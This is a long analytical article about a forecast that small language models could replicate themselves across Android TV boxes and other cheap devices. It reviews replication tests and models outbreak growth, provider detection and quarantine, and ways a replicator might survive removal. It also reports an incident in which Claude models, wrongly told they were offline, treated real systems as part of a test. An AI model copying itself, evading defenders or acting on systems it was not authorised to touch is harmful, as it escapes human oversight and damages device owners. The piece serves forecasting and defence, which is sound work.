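The missing test would be very slow with today's models. Qwen3.6-27B uses all its parameters for every token, about seven times as many as the Gemma model that Anthropic ran on its boxes. If Anthropic's time estimate for Gemma grew in proportion, Qwen3.6-27B would need three to six weeks to prepare one new device. Qwen3.5-9B would be much quicker, but it reached no machines in the eight-machine test.

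### Does this make the end of 2026 more likely?

Other replication tests support the forecast for the milestone that Anthropic dated, which is a small model matching GLM-5.2 in the simplified test. That test required no login, so the fair comparison is with the 28 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B got inside Palisade's target. It produced a working copy in 16 of them, or 57%. The table applies that rate to the seven machines GLM-5.2 had to reach, assuming that attempts are independent and that the model notices when one fails.

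| Attempts allowed per machine | Chance of reaching all seven |
| --- | --- |
| One | 2% |
| Up to three | 56% |
| Up to five | 90% |

GLM-5.2 reached all seven in 80% of its trials. A model already public in May might therefore come close to that level with enough time to retry. The task would also be easier than in Palisade's test, because Llama3.1-8B is less than a third of that model's size.

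The main assumption is that emulated Android devices are no harder to set up than Linux servers with A100s. Anthropic's results give reason to doubt this, since Gemma4-26B-A4B scored zero despite being almost as large as Qwen3.6-27B. But Gemma uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, and press accounts do not list Qwen3.6-27B among the four models in the eight-machine test. Including it would have been an obvious check on the forecast.

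These results are stronger evidence than another point on the trend line because they measure replication directly. Based on comparisons of general ability, spring 2027 seemed somewhat more likely than December. Palisade's test is a good reason to move that estimate earlier. The worm experiment is another, because better software could help a small model pass even if the model itself doesn't improve.

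Other replication tests barely change the odds for Anthropic's broader claim about smart ovens and TV boxes. Every model that copied its own weights in these tests copied them to a machine with a powerful processor, and the smallest processor described in the three studies from 2025 and 2026 had 80 GB of memory.

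## Would a model able to copy itself spread in practice?

A self-copying model would spread only if each copy made, on average, more than one new copy before it stopped working. Palisade's test showed that a small model can copy itself several times in a row, but the researchers supplied the targets and nobody tried to remove the copies. Outside a test, someone or something would also have to start the process, and the model would need enough devices it could reach to keep spreading.

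### What could start it

The simplest way for a model to start spreading is for a criminal to tell it to, as the researchers did in their tests. A criminal who already ran a botnet could use ordinary software to put the model on thousands of devices at once, skipping the slow early stage. Starting with 1,000 copies instead of one would skip the first ten doublings.

Spread could also start by accident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes such a mistake from the summer. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, the test environment was online. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. They were running without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models.

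If the mistake involving Claude happened in a replication test of a small open-weight model, it would release a program with instructions to spread. Anthropic guarded against this with a firewall around its eight machines. An accidental release would probably begin with one copy or a few, so it would be much more likely to die out than a deliberate one.

### How many devices are within reach

Many devices are badly protected. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in January that two-thirds of the devices infected with Kimwolf were Android TV boxes with no security built in, according to the security company Synthient. Home routers normally keep outsiders away from the devices behind them, but KrebsOnSecurity warned that people could probably no longer rely on this protection.

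Synthient also found around six million vulnerable internet addresses, according to Security Boulevard's *What’s On the Tube Or Rather in the Tube*. If each address were one suitable TV box, the boxes could hold 400,000 copies of the 26B model that Anthropic split across fifteen boxes. The true number is surely lower, because some devices will have too little memory and others will be too far apart to work together.

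According to Security Boulevard, the boxes also often come from the factory with unwanted code from proxy providers, companies that sell the use of other people's home connections. A replicator would have to share 4 GB of memory with that code or remove it. Mirai's developers faced a similar problem and had their program shut down rival malware.

### When copying outpaces removal

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For a replicator, R is the average number of working copies each copy makes before it stops working. The number of copies grows if R is above 1, and the copies eventually die out if R stays below 1. 量子位 reports that Zhou and Freeman use the same idea and recommend reducing R below 1.

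Suppose that every copy makes one new copy every three days and none of them ever fails. The total then doubles every three days. Going from one copy to 133,000, the most that a botnet of Kimwolf's size could run, takes about 17 doublings:

log₂(133,000) ≈ 17

That is 51 days at three days per doubling, or 119 days at seven. Most of the growth comes late. With three-day doublings, there would be about 1,000 copies after a month, and the other 132,000 would appear in the next three weeks.

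If a share *q* of all copies, old and new, stops working at the end of each three-day round because defenders find them or owners unplug the machines, the total changes by a factor of 2 × (1 − *q*) per round, and R is (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

| Copies lost every three days | R | Time from one copy to 133,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No limit | 51 days |
| 10% | 9 | 60 days |
| 25% | 3 | 87 days |
| 40% | 1.5 | 194 days |
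| 50% | 1 | No growth on average |
| 60% | 0.67 | Dies out |

If the copies doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove half of them every three days to stop their number from growing. Removing a quarter would only slow the growth. Defenders would have a week to remove half if the copies doubled weekly, but only an hour against a worm that doubled hourly. Slow copying therefore helps defenders a great deal, provided they notice the copies and act.

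The times in the table are averages, and a small outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. At a loss of 40% per round, an outbreak that starts with one copy would die out 44% of the time, while one that starts with ten would die out about 0.03% of the time. Chance therefore offers some protection against an accident, but almost none against a criminal who can start many copies on a botnet.

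If a replicator ran each copy on fifteen boxes and couldn't replace the ones it lost, losing 4.5% of its boxes every three days would break half of its copies in that time. To keep growing, it would need boxes that lasted more than about 65 days on average. A 9B model running on five boxes could withstand losses of up to 13% every three days.

A replicator could survive heavier losses by repairing itself, but a broken chain can't run the model to work out a repair. Ordinary software would have to find a replacement device, or another copy would have to help. A restart could also erase the replicator's set-up and, with it, days of work. Restarts removed Mirai from devices too, but that hardly mattered because it could infect the same device again within minutes. A replicator could avoid the loss by saving its files to permanent storage, though that would leave gigabytes of evidence on the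 device.

### Where the "doubling time of days" comes from

Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up inference on cheap hardware takes 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. If each copy spends that long making the next one and never fails, the total doubles every 1.2 to 2.1 days with Qwen and every 3.0 to 6.3 days with Gemma, which is consistent with the doubling time they expect.

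Failed attempts would slow this down. In its first generation, Qwen succeeded 45% of the time. If a failure takes as long as a success, the number of copies grows by 45% per round instead of doubling:

doubling time = length of a round × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.45

This is about 1.9 rounds, or 2.2 to 4.0 days for Qwen, which is still "days".

The estimate for Gemma is harder to interpret because each copy needs fifteen boxes. One new copy would take between 44 and 94 days if the model had to work out the set-up separately for every box. It probably wouldn't have to, because once a model has written a script that works on one box, ordinary software can run it on fourteen identical ones in far less time.

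Later copies could use the same shortcut. A replicator would need days of slow reasoning only for each new type of device, so it could spread much faster than Anthropic expects if it kept meeting the same few types of TV box. On a mixture of unfamiliar devices, it would have to repeat the slow reasoning for each type. 虎嗅网 adds that the set-up times assume an unoptimised configuration, so better inference software would also shorten them.

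Home upload speeds matter less than the file sizes suggest. Sending Gemma's 13 GB of compressed weights at 10 megabits per second takes 2.9 hours, which is short compared with 71 hours of set-up. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 29 hours, a serious delay. But if the fifteen boxes were in different homes, each could upload just its own share of the model, about 0.9 GB, which would take 12 minutes at 10 megabits per second.

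Slow inference is the main limit for now, but uploading would become the main one if a replicator reused its scripts or if the machines ran the model ten times faster.

### The case for and against containment

A network of infected devices would have no central point to shut off, so defenders would have to clean up or disconnect the devices one by one. Fixing one type of TV box wouldn't stop a replicator that could adapt to others. 量子位 reports that the researchers call such a network a "digital slime mold", after an organism that has no brain and survives being cut into pieces.

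According to Stanciuc, Zhou and Freeman also point out that internet providers could detect a spreading model because it would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. The providers could then quarantine the affected customers. 量子位 writes that a provider's monitoring would immediately detect a TV box moving gigabytes of data.

A provider could probably spot the traffic. TV boxes receive gigabytes of video every day but have little reason to send any. 虎嗅网 mentions another sign, steady growth in communication between devices. A model split across several homes would have to pass data between them for every token, so this sign would be present whenever the model was running, even when it wasn't copying itself.

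The Kimwolf botnet suggests that this kind of traffic is easier to notice than to stop. In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Smith (2026) asked larger internet providers to help smaller ones deal with infected customers. Most of the infected devices were relaying other people's traffic through home connections, which Smith found hard to stop. Elsewhere in the thread, a small provider described TV boxes that took up a customer's whole connection, "moving TBs of data a day". The provider wanted a mainstream news report to show customers who called to complain about slow internet.

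A replicator's 13 GB would be about 1% of a terabyte, so it could easily go unnoticed on a box that was already that busy. These providers knew which customers had infected boxes and still struggled to get rid of the infections.

In a reply under the same title, Burke (2026) explained why warnings often fail. People buy these boxes to watch pirated sport and television. When someone tells them a box is full of malware, Burke wrote, they "will just tell you you're wrong" and keep using it. A quarantine doesn't need the owner's agreement, but it requires a provider to cut off a paying customer who thinks nothing is wrong. Many small providers would hesitate to do that to thousands of people, especially within three days.

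Companies are better protected than homes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an article about Palisade's test, reports that security experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". This is a good reason to doubt that a frontier model could spread unseen through a company, but a weaker reason to doubt that a 13 GB model could do so in a house where nobody monitors the network.

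### What device-security laws can do

Laws can reduce the number of easy targets. 量子位 cites the UK's ban on shipping connected devices with weak default passwords, and suggests that higher standards could remove more than half of the opportunities for low-effort attacks of this kind.

That seems optimistic for the devices in Anthropic's warning. The UK rules apply to new products, not to boxes already in people's homes. Kimwolf's infections were concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States, where British law doesn't apply. A better password also doesn't help much if the box leaves the factory with malware on it.

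Halving the number of vulnerable devices would slow a replicator much less than vaccinating half of a population slows a disease. Vaccination at that level roughly halves R, because an infected person meets a limited number of people and half of them are now immune. A replicator can try thousands of addresses in the time it takes to set itself up on one device, so with half as many targets it would search a little longer and spread at almost the same pace. It would run out of targets at half the size, only one doubling earlier.

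Quarantines lower R directly because they shorten the life of each copy. Security rules mainly limit how large an outbreak can become, at least until vulnerable devices are so rare that finding one takes as long as setting it up. The rules are still worth having because a limit of 10,000 copies is much better than one of 400,000, and they also protect against ordinary botnets.

虎嗅网 advises households to install updates, change default passwords, turn off unused remote access, and keep smart devices on a separate network from computers with important files. It also suggests replacing products that no longer get security updates. For an off-brand TV box, replacement is probably the only one of these measures that would reliably work.

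### What would a model add to a botnet?

Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, a feature for the technology site Engadget, considers the threat "less novel than it seems". Ordinary malware already does much of what Anthropic warns about, and some botnets have had no central server. Even these can sometimes be shut down. Mozi, a botnet of infected routers and video recorders that passed instructions to one another, collapsed in August 2023 after somebody sent the devices a command that switched the malware off.

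A conventional botnet also takes over each device far faster. Security Boulevard quotes researchers who found that when someone connects a vulnerable box to a home network, Kimwolf "will have scanned and exploited the device within minutes". Anthropic estimates that Gemma would take at least 71 hours. Gemma's compressed weights are also more than 10,000 times as large as Mirai's program, which was well under a megabyte.

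The difference in total time may be smaller. KrebsOnSecurity describes Kimwolf's growth as explosive, but it took place over months. A replicator that doubled every three days with no losses would reach the same number of devices in 51 days. Once a botnet can take over a device in minutes, its growth depends mostly on finding new devices and keeping the ones it has, and a replicator would face those limits too.

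Guan and colleagues point out that traditional worms such as WannaCry, which spread through Windows computers in 2017, rely on flaws that their creators chose in advance, so defenders can halt them by fixing those flaws. A worm with a language model could change its approach and look for another way in. Ars Technica, in the passage Slashdot reproduces, also sees this adaptability as the reason AI worms could be a much greater threat than Mirai.

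This advantage is smallest on the devices in Anthropic's forecast. An old worm keeps working on a TV box that never gets a security update, so a model would have little to adapt to. Adapting matters more on computers whose owners install updates, but those are harder to break into and more likely to have someone watching them.

An attacker could get most of the benefit without putting a model on every device. A much stronger model, running on the attacker's own computer, could write the code for each new type of TV box. A conventional worm could then deliver it to all the boxes of that type within minutes. This would be faster and would not require chains of fifteen devices or leave 13 GB files behind. Watkins told Live Science that attackers were a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet" by themselves.

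Criminals also have little use for a model on the boxes they already control. They make money by renting out home connections or flooding websites with traffic, and neither requires a language model. Running one would take up memory and slow the box down, which might lead its owner to throw it away.

A replicator that carries its own model would differ most from a conventional botnet after its creator was gone. When police arrest a conventional botnet's operators, nobody is left to update it for new devices, and it tends to shrink as owners replace their old ones. A replicator could keep adapting without its creator. This would be of little use to a criminal who wants a steady income and needs to stay in control, but it would suit someone who wanted to cause lasting disruption. It would also make an accidental release much harder to clean up.

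## What would count as the forecast coming true, and has it?

Anthropic's dated forecast was only that a small model would match GLM-5.2's result in the eight-machine test by the end of 2026. A model spreading itself across people's TV boxes would settle the argument over the forecast, but the forecast could come true without that. As of 5 December 2026, it was unconfirmed. The small models that Anthropic tested in October had all scored zero, but a model it didn't test, or one released since, may already be good enough.

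### Four possible tests

Readers could hold the forecast to any of four standards. The table lists them from the easiest to the hardest.

| Test | What has to happen | Anthropic's timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score match | A model of 30 billion parameters or fewer does as well as GLM-5.2 in the same eight-machine test | End of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate |
| Self-hosted match | It does so while running on the machines it reaches | "Soon after" |
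| Protected devices | It also gets into devices with ordinary protection | "Months away", at least for devices on sale in shops |
| Sighting | Someone finds a small-model replicator spreading in the world | None |

Several headlines implied one of the harder tests. BriefTea's *Small AI models could self-replicate on smart devices by year-end* applied Anthropic's date to real products. The sixty-word summary underneath mentioned neither GLM-5.2 nor the condition about past progress, so its readers would expect a small model to be copying itself between smart devices by New Year. ABC News also had small devices in its headline, but only said "soon". The Euronews headline, which said that AI "will soon self-replicate and spread", came closest to promising that people would see it happen.

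Zhou and Freeman took their date from an index of general ability, but a small model that only equals GLM-5.2's score on that index shouldn't count, because the "capability level" in their sentence refers to end-to-end replication. They also don't say whether the model has to be released or tested by 31 December. Release is the more sensible reading, since testing a model doesn't make it more capable. On that reading, the answer might not be known until well into 2027.

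### Where each test stands

Small models would still be about one point short of GLM-5.2's index score on 5 December if they followed the researchers' trend line (13.7 × 26 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.0).

Qwen3.6-27B is the obvious model to try first on the eight-machine test, because it copied itself in Palisade Research's test in May. If it passed, the forecast would have come true before Anthropic published it.

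Testing for the self-hosted match would take a fairly small change to Anthropic's experiment, at least for a 9B model. The emulated machines could hold Llama3.1-8B, whose weights take up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and Qwen3.5-9B needs half a gigabyte more. The researchers could tell Qwen to install itself instead of Llama, then turn off the first machine and the separate server once a copy was working. If the copies carried on, Qwen would pass the test.

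The same test would need more hardware on real TV boxes. A 9B model takes about five boxes, so the original and one copy would need ten. For Gemma4-26B-A4B, the original and one copy would need thirty, costing about $1,650 at the price Anthropic paid.

Palisade's model has already met the self-hosting requirement on data-centre processors, since each copy in its chain ran on the machine it had broken into. Before the forecast, Anthropic co-founder Clark went further, writing in issue 467 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that "self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". He was describing the university worm by Guan and colleagues, which relied on an outside model while spreading and so would have failed a self-hosting test.

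The protected-devices test is difficult to judge because "ordinary protection" varies widely between products. A model could pass on the worst TV boxes without any skill at breaking in, while a smart oven from a large manufacturer is probably much harder. A fair test would use a couple of dozen common devices, bought in shops and set up as they would be in a normal household, and report the result for each type. Anthropic's machines had no login and Palisade's had planted flaws, so neither set was much like that.

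Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that a full rogue replicator did not exist yet. How reassuring a lack of sightings is depends on how fast a replicator would spread. Suppose someone released a single copy on 12 October and nothing ever stopped it. If it doubled every three days, there would be about 260,000 copies on nearly four million boxes by 5 December, and somebody would surely have noticed. If it doubled every week, there would be about 210 copies on some 3,200 boxes. That is about 0.05% of the six million vulnerable addresses that Synthient counted, and it could easily be missed.

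To count a botnet as a sighting of a self-replicating model, investigators would have to find the model's weights on the hijacked devices and show that the model was directing the copying. They would need both because a criminal could also install a model on those devices with ordinary software.

### What an outsider would need

To check the score match, an outsider would need the test environment, the framework, the scoring rule and enough trials. 量子位's account only outlines the environment. It omits the model's instructions, the time limit and the number of retries allowed, and doesn't mention a public release of the environment or the framework. Anthropic would have good reason to keep the framework private, since it contains most of what someone would need to build a working worm.

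The framework matters because the score depends on both the model and the software around it. An outsider could get a small model through the test by building a better framework than Anthropic's, without improving the model, or could fail with a good enough model because their framework was worse.

An outsider could get around this by also running GLM-5.2 in the rebuilt test. If it again reached every machine in most trials, the new test would be about as hard as the old one. If it failed, a small model's failure would be very weak evidence against the forecast. Anthropic could also give its framework privately to UK AISI or CAISI, which already test models for dangerous abilities and could publish only the scores.

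The scoring rule has to settle some dull but important questions:

- Does a model have to reach all eight machines in four of five trials, or is the same average number of machines enough?
- May it read notes from earlier attempts?
- Does a version count if someone trained it specially for replication?

The most important question is whether a specially trained model counts. If one self-replicated, it would satisfy the forecast's wording. But Anthropic worked out the date from a trend line for general-purpose models, so this would be weak evidence that its method was sound.

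Five trials are too few. The table shows how often a test would give the wrong result for two hypothetical models, one that reaches the whole network 80% of the time (GLM-5.2's observed rate) and one that does so 50% of the time.

| Trials | Full successes needed to pass | 80% model fails | 50% model passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 6% |
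| 30 | 20 | 3% | 5% |

Twenty trials would be a reasonable minimum, for GLM-5.2 as well as for the small model.

Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If testers gave five trials each to ten small models that all had a true success rate of 50%, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded at least four times. Any model that passes should therefore have to repeat the result in a fresh set of trials.

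### Watching for the threshold

According to The Dispute Index, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes able to do something that earlier models could not. On this reading, whether anyone is checking when a small model crosses one matters more than whether it does so in December or in March.

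This seems a better use of the post than arguing about its title, and GLM-5.2 shows why checking is necessary. Lambert notes that its name made it look like a small update to GLM-5.1, and that Z.ai first offered it to its coding subscribers on a Saturday. Yet he considered it a step change for open agents that crossed a threshold he had been monitoring. A small model that could replicate might be released just as quietly, with a minor version number and benchmark scores that didn't cover replication.

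The eight-machine score gives little warning of this. Palisade's stage-by-stage counts are more useful. If Anthropic published the same breakdown for each new small model, outsiders could see when one was getting close.

### What would a near miss mean?

Some near misses would hardly count against the forecast. A 35-billion-parameter model that passed in December would be over the cutoff, but it would need only 17.5 GB at 4 bits, compared with 15 GB for a model at the limit, and that difference wouldn't matter to a defender. A 27B model that completed three trials out of five would fall short of GLM-5.2's score, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would complete exactly three 20% of the time.

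Points on the researchers' chart typically fall about seven weeks of progress from the trend line, if the chart covers two years. If small models become able to self-replicate after the deadline but by mid-February 2027, the delay would therefore be an ordinary error, and would suggest only that Anthropic should have given a range of dates. A delay past early April would be more than twice the typical error, and harder to attribute to chance.

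Any delay should be measured against the 80 days left in 2026 when Zhou and Freeman made their forecast. A small model that arrived on 31 January would have taken 111 days instead of 80, an overrun of 39%. Counting from GLM-5.2's first release on 13 June would reduce the overrun to 15% (232 days instead of 201), but most of that time had already passed when they made the forecast.

The forecast also assumed that small models would keep improving on the index at their past rate, and that a small model with GLM-5.2's index score would be about as good at replication as GLM-5.2. Either assumption could fail without the other, so an assessment of the method should consider both index and replication scores.

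| | Passes the eight-machine test | Fails the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Small model reaches GLM-5.2's index score** | The method worked | The trend held, but the index was a poor guide to replication |
| **Small model falls short on the index** | The forecast came true, but not for the reason given | Progress was slower than the trend, and the link to replication remains untested |

A small model that reached the index score but failed the test would do the most damage to the method, because a few more months of rising scores wouldn't necessarily lead to a pass. This result is quite plausible, particularly if GLM-5.2 is unusually good at agent work for its general ability.

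A single result would be only weak evidence about whether the method is sound. Suppose the forecast had a 60% chance of coming true if the method is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. Someone who started out 50% confident that the method is sound would be 67% confident after a success and 36% confident after a failure.

A better check would be to test the method on past data. Epoch AI publishes its index, so an outsider could fit the line to small models released by the end of 2025 and see how well it predicted those released in 2026. They could then repeat this with earlier cut-off dates. Checking the link to replication would take new experiments on models spread between the ones that scored zero and GLM-5.2.
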